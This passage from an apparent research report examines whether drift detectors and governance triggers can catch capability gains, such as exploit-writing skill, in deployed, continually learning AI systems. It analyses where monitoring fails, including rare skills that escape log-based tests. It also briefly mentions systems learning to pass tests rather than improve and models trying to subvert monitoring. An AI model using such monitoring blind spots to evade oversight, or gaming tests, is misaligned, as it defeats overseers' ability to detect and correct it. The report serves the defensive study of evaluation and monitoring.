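| Require explicit evidence of cause and effect | −4.3 | +8.2 |

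Storing an interaction as a whole kept related events together but made statements that contradicted something said elsewhere harder to find. Storing facts separately had the opposite effect. A revision avoided this trade-off by keeping each timeline together but storing contradictory claims separately, which improved both scores, by 0.9 and 2.7 points.

Large changes of this kind can nearly cancel out in the overall score. In the larger BEAM set, 30% of the questions are about changes over time and 20% involve missing or conflicting evidence. If the other three scores stayed the same, storing each fact separately would raise the overall score by 0.20 × 12.9 − 0.30 × 6.9, or about half a point. An alarm on the overall error rate would probably miss both the 13-point gain and the 7-point loss.

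An operator could monitor each capability separately, but would first have to sort requests by capability, which is difficult. Given only the text of 700 BEAM questions, GPT-5.5 chose the benchmark's own category just 48% of the time. For example, one question asks about a user's education, which the conversations never mention. It tests whether the agent will decline to answer, but its text alone looks like a request for a fact.

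### The same agent can learn different lessons

Two copies of an agent can do the same tasks in the same order and still end up with different skills. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two ways of keeping notes on web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini, and ran each experiment three times. Results varied more between runs with notes than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons.

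On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart when the agent kept no notes and 7.8 points apart when it kept notes using a method called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, but it makes sense that notes would increase it, because early luck affects what the agent writes down, which affects how it handles later tasks.

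The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order of WebArena, the second-largest of the task collections, early tasks tend to be easier than later ones. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the average success rate was 4.5 points lower than with no notes.

The notes suggest why. On map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load a route in time, so the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula later. In other notes, the agent recommended programming interfaces it couldn't access.

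When the model that wrote the notes was given the scoring rules, error messages and a clearer description of the environment, the success rate in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%. This was still below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without notes.

An operator running many copies of a learning agent therefore can't assume they have all learned the same things. An 8-point gap between identical setups could also hide a modest gain in a single before-and-after comparison, though not one as large as GPT-4o's on the Game of 24.

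### Testing a lesson before keeping it

An agent can avoid some bad lessons by testing them first. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons that helped with similar tasks often did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and that broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

In their method, the agent adopts each new lesson temporarily and tries it on three sets of tasks. The first contains tasks where the lesson should help, the second contains tasks where it might mislead, and the third contains tasks that the agent already solves. The agent keeps the lesson only if

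- the average gain on the first set is large enough
- the share of failures on the second set is low enough
- the average loss on the third set is small enough.

If a lesson helps but fails in a clearly separate group of cases, the agent can narrow the lesson's scope once and retest it. With this method, 3.6% of the lessons the agent kept were harmful.

These tests are capability probes run exactly when the system changes. Unlike the tests for harmful shifts, they measure improvement, but only where the lesson predicts it. In the third set, only losses count. If a lesson also made the agent better at some unrelated task, the lesson could pass all three tests without anyone noticing that gain.

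### Does improvement carry over to new tasks?

The clearest evidence on untargeted tasks comes from work on harnesses, the code that surrounds a model. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit an agent's harness and keep the edits that seemed to help. They then moved the improved harness to new tasks.

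In one experiment, Yu and colleagues developed two harnesses on three text-classification datasets, and both improved at the kind of task they had practised. The researchers then tested them on eight other datasets before editing them further. One harness scored 71.4, up from 68.6 for its original version, while the other scored 72.9, down from 75.7. Both harnesses came from the same editing procedure, but each result reflects a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who saw only the gains on practised tasks could not have predicted whether performance on other tasks would rise or fall.

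A harness can also suit one model but not another. Yu and colleagues improved a harness for office tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and then used it with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini scored 68.4 with the improved harness and 73.9 with the original.

The study mainly tested whether a record of past edits would help with further improvement. For each recurring problem, the record lists the edits the language model tried, the reason for each, the predicted result and the actual result. The researchers developed ten coding harnesses independently and made two copies of each. One copy continued with the record and the other without it, both on a new, harder set of tasks. The average score started at 18.4. After ten more rounds, it was 21.7 with the record and 19.3 without it, and the copy with the record did better in nine of the ten pairs (p = 0.003).

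The two copies in each pair started with the same harness, so they would have scored the same on a capability probe. Yet the copies with the record gained more than three times as much as the copies without it. A probe measures only what a system can do now, so an operator deciding how often to retest a learning system would also need to know something about its rate of improvement.

### Hacking skill in Claude Mythos

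The hypothetical coding assistant becomes good at finding software flaws while doing everyday programming. Anthropic describes something similar in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first released only to a limited group.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. They asked each model to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

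Anthropic's researchers write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and they attribute its hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic later said that Sonnet 5's weaker hacking skills also probably came from its general capabilities.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from four days after the announcement, disputes this account. It suggests that Mythos was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and argues that such tasks are almost ideal for training in which a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

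Anthropic's statement is more credible than the suspicion in the blog post, because the company knows what it trained the model on. But the word "explicitly" is ambiguous. Ordinary programming includes finding and fixing bugs, which is similar to finding security flaws, so the model may have been trained on closely related tasks. Someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with security-related tasks and one without, and compare their skills to settle the question.

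The improvement is well supported. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in its own evaluations that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. We would expect this if general progress produces hacking skill, but also if both companies had trained their models for hacking.

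These comparisons are between separate models, so they don't show a single system learning after deployment. But they make the assistant's improvement more plausible, and they show how quickly an assessment can go out of date. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Skill can also change between versions with the same product name. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the first. The newer version completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The institute found the improvement by rerunning its hacking tests.

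Even a good set of probes can become too easy. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's existing security tests, so Carlini and colleagues had it search real software for unknown flaws instead. Another large gain might barely have changed its scores on the old tests.

### The Game of 24 and each kind of detector

GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 is large, well documented and easy to measure, so it is a good test case for drift detectors. Suppose an operator collects the system's answers to 100 puzzles when it has detailed instructions but no notes, then collects its answers to similar puzzles once the Python program is in its notes. Accuracy rises from 19% to about 99%.

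Claude 3.5 Sonnet also saved notes, but with the same detailed instructions its accuracy rose only from 10% to 14%. An informative detector should respond very differently to the two systems.

Suzgun and colleagues measured accuracy, not drift, so the table below is inferred from how each detector works rather than from experiments. "No alarm" means no more alarms than the detector would raise if nothing had changed.

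| Detector | GPT-4o (19% to 99%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (10% to 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| PSI or embeddings of the puzzles | No alarm | No alarm |
| Embeddings of the full answers | Alarm | Uncertain |
| Drift Detection Method (DDM) | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two-sided Page–Hinkley with a fixed reference | Alarm after about 63 puzzles | Alarm after about 1,400 puzzles |
| Label-free accuracy estimate with an old calibration | Depends on confidence | Depends on confidence |
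| Test for harmful shifts | No alarm | No alarm |
| Test for changed output, model alone | No alarm | No alarm |
| Test for changed output, whole agent | Alarm | Alarm |

A detector that compares embeddings of the answers would probably raise an alarm for GPT-4o, because the model switched from doing arithmetic to writing Python. With 100 answers in each sample and 32 dimensions, the alarm requires a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.27, and a change in nearly every answer could easily produce a larger one. A PSI that compared the shares of answers with and without code would respond the same way. But neither test would show that the answers had improved, because a switch to Python programs that never worked could produce much the same result.

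The two-sided Page–Hinkley test does best in the table. It would detect GPT-4o's gain quickly and show its direction, but would take far longer to respond to Claude's small gain. The test requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, which a short script can do by checking whether the expression equals 24 and uses each number once.

A two-sided detector would still need a baseline of error rates from before the agent started using notes. GPT-4o learned so quickly that it got only one of the 100 puzzles wrong in its best run with notes. If the operator started the detector at the same time as the notes, and the detector waited for 30 cases before testing, its baseline would come from the already improved system and there would be no gain left to detect.

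Label-free estimates are harder to predict. An estimate based on an old calibration would stay at 19% unless GPT-4o's confidence changed. Its confidence might well rise, since copying a program from the prompt leaves little doubt about the next token. But an agent could copy a bad method from its notes just as confidently, as the web-browsing agent may have done with the haversine formula.

Agreement with another model would also be a poor guide, because many puzzles have several solutions and two perfect systems might give different ones.

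Tests for changed output would find no change in GPT-4o itself. They would flag a change if applied to the whole agent, which adds its notes to every prompt. But they would do so for Claude's notes as well as GPT-4o's, even though one system gained 4 points and the other gained 80.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to detection, because every request was a puzzle. In a service where fewer than one request in 160 was a puzzle, even an 80-point gain on puzzles would raise the overall average score by less than the Page–Hinkley test's default tolerance.

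Suzgun and colleagues have released their data, results and code, so other researchers could check many of these predictions by running the detectors on the recorded puzzles and answers.

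## What the cases share, and whether drift can signal a need to re-test

The drift detectors that would miss GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 would do so for different reasons. An operator can fix some of these problems by changing a setting, but a task's rarity is harder to overcome because it limits every test that relies on records of ordinary use.

The table applies the four questions to the six families of detector.

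| Detector | What it compares | Direction | Tasks it covers | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | Shares of inputs or scores in bins | Reacts to any change, doesn't show which way | Whatever users send | Usually fixed |
| Tests on embeddings | Embedded requests or answers | Reacts to any change, doesn't show which way | Whatever users send | Fixed or moving |
| Error-rate alarms | Scored errors | One-sided or two-sided, depending on the detector and its settings | Scored tasks | Often moving |
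| Label-free accuracy estimates | The model's confidence, or its agreement with other models | Two-sided by default in NannyML | Tasks like those used for calibration | Fixed calibration |
| Tests for harmful shift | Errors, or a stand-in for them | One-sided | Tasks for which the operator has chosen a loss | Fixed |
| Tests for changed output | Answers or token probabilities on set prompts | Reacts to any change, doesn't show which way | The tester's own prompts | Fixed or moving |

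### Why each one may miss a gain

The PSI and embedding tests can't detect a change in the model when they are applied to requests, and they can't tell a capability gain from a new writing style when they are applied to answers.

Error-rate alarms miss capability gains for more mundane reasons. Some don't respond when the error rate falls, and others keep updating their baseline until the improved model's error rate looks normal. A two-sided test with a fixed reference avoids both problems on scored tasks.

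Label-free performance estimates rely on a calibration made for an older model unless the operator recalibrates after each update. Tests for harmful shift are guaranteed to rarely raise an alarm when a model improves, though an operator can reverse them to detect improvement instead.

Tests for changes in output react to capability gains but also to almost every other kind of update, and they may miss a skill that an agent keeps in its notes.

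Even after all these repairs, a detector that works from ordinary traffic needs some requests of the right kind.

### A ceiling for any test on the logs

Suppose an operator logs every request and answer and can run any possible test on the log. The system's behaviour has changed on only one kind of request, which makes up a fraction p of traffic.

The chance that a request is of some other kind is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent requests are all of other kinds is (1 − p)ⁿ. A log like that could just as easily have come from the old system, and the test will raise an alarm on it exactly as often as before. We can split the power of the test into two parts:

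power = P(alarm, no relevant request) + P(alarm, at least one relevant request).

The first part is the same for the old system and the new one, so it can't exceed the false-alarm rate. The second can't exceed the chance that the log contains a relevant request. Therefore

power ≤ false-alarm rate + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The invented coding assistant handles about 300,000 requests a month, and one in a million is a request to find exploitable flaws in software. The chance that a month contains at least one such request is 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, no test on a month of logs can have power above about 31%.

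That ceiling is generous because it assumes a test could recognise the new skill from a single answer, when the assistant already succeeded 5% of the time before the gain and succeeds only 60% of the time now. If only the success rate has changed, we can replace p with 0.55 × p, and the ceiling falls to about 20%. An operator who checked every answer and raised an alarm on finding a working exploit would raise one in about 16% of months after the gain and 1.5% of months before it. A general-purpose test, such as one run on embeddings of the answers, does far worse.

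The ceiling rises slowly as the log grows, reaching 80% after about 1.4 million requests, or four and a half months of traffic. A larger reference sample makes no difference, because n includes only the requests since the change.

How much the bound matters depends heavily on p. If a task makes up one request in 100,000, the ceiling for a month of logs is 100%, so the bound rules nothing out and the difficulty is knowing what to look for. If it makes up one request in ten million, the ceiling is 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

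### What the ceiling assumes

The result is simple arithmetic, so its weak points are its assumptions:

- **Users ask for the same things as before.** If they discover the skill and send more flaw-finding requests, the requests themselves can reveal a change.
- **The system answers every other request as before.** This includes the style of its answers and anything else the log records, such as response times.
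- **The operator uses only the logs.** Capability probes, comparisons of weights and records of what the system learned are all outside the bound.
- **The requests are independent.** This matters least. If security researchers send their requests in bursts, more months will contain none at all. Whatever the pattern, the chance of at least one relevant request can't exceed n × p, or 30% here, so the ceiling can't exceed 35%.

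The most doubtful assumption is that everything else stays the same. A programmer who becomes good at finding security flaws has usually improved at other programming tasks too, and the same may be true of an AI system. If so, an operator could notice the gain through better results on tasks that somebody measures.

### Do skills rise together?

Test scores give this objection a good deal of support. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard of 421 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Among the 96 configurations with a score on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

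Zhu also tried to predict models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the others. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. For each of these four, a model's average score on the other eleven explained about 77% of the variation in scores on that benchmark.

Other studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's, so it is only partly independent evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviewed two older studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a single capability score for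 each model predicted most benchmark results well.

If the coding assistant's new skill came from a broad improvement, even a small rise in its everyday success rate would be easy to detect. If the rate rose from 92% to 93%, for example, a two-sided Page–Hinkley test with a fixed reference and default settings would raise an alarm after about 10,000 scored requests, or one day. The ceiling on log tests would not apply, because the assistant's answers to ordinary requests would have changed. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which would be a gain of this sort.

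### Where the correlation breaks down

The correlations are weaker for some pairs of skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, which tests hard general knowledge. Some of the paper's correlations use as few as five models, so this figure could be due to chance. Ho and colleagues describe a more systematic exception, in which an analysis of nearly the same data as theirs found a second component that distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

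Much of the overall correlation may also reflect release dates. Developers improve many things between one model and the next, so newer models tend to do better at almost everything, including skills that are largely unrelated. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no reduction. The drop was larger, at 24 points, when the analysis used one entry per base model.

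The general factor remains after the adjustment, and the improvement that the adjustment removes is real. But an operator who watches one system can't rely on all the differences between a 2024 model and a 2026 model.

A bigger problem for the objection is that these studies compare separate models, so none of the correlations above measures whether one system's skills rise together as it learns. A new model usually has better training data and more computing power, which should help with many tasks. Learning in use can be much narrower. GPT-4o's saved program solved the Game of 24 and would be useless for almost anything else, and revisions to an agent's memory often raised one capability while lowering another.

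Even between models, Zhu's single-index predictions were rough, typically missing by about half the between-model standard deviation. A rise in measured scores is therefore a good reason to test other skills, but it can't show how much those skills have improved.

The objection seems right about broad retraining but doubtful about an agent that learns a new trick. It also helps only operators whose detectors are set to flag improvements, and only on tasks hard enough to leave room for scores to rise.

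### What a quiet month is worth

A drift alarm is useful if it raises the probability that the model has gained a new skill, even if it doesn't identify the skill.

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 2% chance that the coding assistant has gained its flaw-finding skill by the start of a given month. The best test the bound could allow has 31% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the operator runs it on that month's logs, an alarm would raise the chance of a gain from 2% to about 11%, which is ample reason to spend an hour on probes.

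A month without an alarm would lower the chance from 2% to about 1.5%, so the operator would learn almost nothing, even though the chart would look reassuring. Logs can therefore justify an extra test of a rare skill, but a month without alarms is a poor reason to skip a scheduled one.

Some drift alarms give no added reason to re-test for capability gains. An alarm that goes off after every update doesn't change the probability of a gain, and an alarm for harmful shift can be evidence against a gain on the measured task.

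### Drift bounds need a distance

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed drift bounds that would automatically trigger a new evaluation once a system moved "some measurable distance" from its tested state. Its post doesn't specify that distance, and the initiative acknowledges that none of the post's proposals is fully developed.

The choice of distance decides which gains the rule would catch. The table gives examples for five possible choices.

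| Distance measured in | A gain it could miss | A change that could exceed the limit without a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A procedure saved in the agent's notes | Random noise added to the weights |
| Output on set prompts | A skill the agent retrieves only for relevant tasks | New hardware or a new writing style |
| Scores on everyday tasks | Flaw-finding | A shift towards easier requests |
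| Time, updates or computing | A useful program written after a few puzzles | Months spent learning users' formatting preferences |
| Scores on capability probes | A skill nobody thought to probe | Practice on leaked probes |

Equal distances between weights can mean very different things, even though weights seem the most natural thing to track in a model that keeps training. A limit strict enough for ordinary fine-tuning could be far too loose for LoRA, which can move the weights much less with each step.

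The Oxford post also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers could identify the 50 internal features that make it refuse harmful requests, a program could check after every update whether those features were still there. The post says the tools for this don't exist yet. Even if they did, a new skill could develop while the refusal features stayed intact, so this would be a better check on safeguards than on capability.

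Another of the post's proposals, a detailed log of what the model learned, might be more useful here. An operator who saw that an update contained many discussions of software exploits would know which probes to run, even if the model's answers to ordinary requests had not changed.

### What NIST asks operators to monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties practitioners have with monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and reports open problems rather than setting a standard.

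Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, including functionality, which covers a system's "functions, capabilities, and features" and so includes capability gains. But they summarize this category as asking whether the system continues to work as intended, and they list detecting "performance degradation and drift" among the barriers. The coding assistant would still work as intended on everyday programming after learning to write exploits.

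Workshop participants called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review when a system's performance moved too far from its baseline. Such a threshold could cover improvement as well as decline. But it would depend on measured performance, so like any other alarm based on scored tasks, it could miss capability gains that those tasks don't measure.

In the discussion of security, participants asked how to monitor for unexpected capabilities and worried about models that try to subvert their monitoring. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search wherever data are easiest to get. Looking for rare skills in ordinary logs fits that description. Rao and colleagues leave open what should trigger a re-evaluation.

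### Grounds for re-testing in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models.

Companies that sign up agree to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. The chapter suggests defining the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used while the model runs, or what the model can access. Most of these could cause a gain, and a company can record them without detecting any change in the model's answers. That avoids the ceiling on log tests, although a trigger based on compute can't show whether the compute produced anything dangerous.

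A company must do a full risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, which might come from further training, new tools or more computing power when the model runs. They also include serious incidents and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

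The chapter doesn't give a numerical threshold for "materially". This leaves room for judgement about very different models, but somebody has to notice the change and decide that it is large enough.

Regular reporting deadlines provide some protection. For its most capable models, a company has to give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, but it would probably need to test the model to be sure.

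The chapter also requires a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable to include a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to bring out everything a model could do. For monitoring after release, it suggests measures that go well beyond checking the model's own logs, such as bug bounties and searches of public forums and known malware, where a working exploit might turn up even if the original request had looked harmless.

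### Anthropic's grounds for a new analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses both a calendar and a comparison between models. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and in December Anthropic (2026) still listed it first among the policy's current and earlier versions.

Under the policy, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. It will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

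This approach measures distance in capability, or in the risk that comes with it, which is closer to what matters than the weights or the style of the answers. But the first trigger applies when Anthropic releases a model, so it wouldn't apply if a released system gained a skill during use. The gain might then go unreported until the next Risk Report. At one update every five hours, a system could go through almost 900 versions in six months.

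"Significantly" has no number attached either, possibly because Anthropic had trouble with an earlier numerical margin. An early policy included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further growth in scale. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. The company couldn't predict such margins confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because rushed tests were less likely to bring out what a model could do.

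Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. Measuring distance from a danger threshold has an advantage over measuring distance from the last tested state, because a small gain matters more when a model is already close to the threshold.

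How long a test result remains useful depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose the coding assistant succeeds at 5% of flaw-finding tasks, its operator considers 50% dangerous, and each update adds 0.55 percentage points. At one update every five hours, the assistant would reach 50% after 82 updates, or about 17 days, so six months between tests would be far too long. A model that gained half a point a month would take more than seven years to reach the same level.

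### What probes add

Probes let the operator choose which tasks the system gets. Five flaw-finding tasks would take more than a year to arrive in the assistant's traffic, but the operator could set five in an afternoon and raise an alarm if the assistant solved at least two. The alarm would go off 2.3% of the time at the old success rate of 5%, and 91% of the time at the new rate of 60%. Five probes would have almost three times the power that the bound allows for any test on 300,000 logged requests, with fewer false alarms.

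Probes of five tasks are small enough to cover many skills. Testing 200 topics would take 1,000 tasks, equal to a tenth of the assistant's daily traffic. If the assistant's success rate was 5% on every topic and had not changed, about four or five topics would still raise an alarm by chance. Testing those topics with five more tasks each would reduce this to about one false alarm in every ten rounds, and the two sets together would still catch 83% of gains as large as the one in flaw-finding.

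These figures assume that the assistant shows what it can do when asked, and getting it to do so takes work. The EU chapter calls efforts to bring out a model's full range of abilities "model elicitation", and Anthropic has admitted that some of its past evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step. Tests also have to include an agent's notes, as GPT-4o's results on the Game of 24 showed. Safeguards can hide a capability too, so the chapter provides for outside evaluators to have access to a version with the fewest safety measures.

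Repeated testing is also difficult when a system keeps learning. The Oxford post warns that the system can learn from the tests, so it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. An operator could avoid this by running the tests on a copy with learning switched off and deleting the copy afterwards. The EU chapter has a related rule that companies may not train on outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

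Evaluators can't write probes for a skill they haven't thought of. The chapter's partial answer is open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore a model for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list. Logs can help direct this search, because an unusual cluster of requests may point to a topic that no probe covers. But if users hardly ever request a task, an evaluator would have to think of it without help from the logs.
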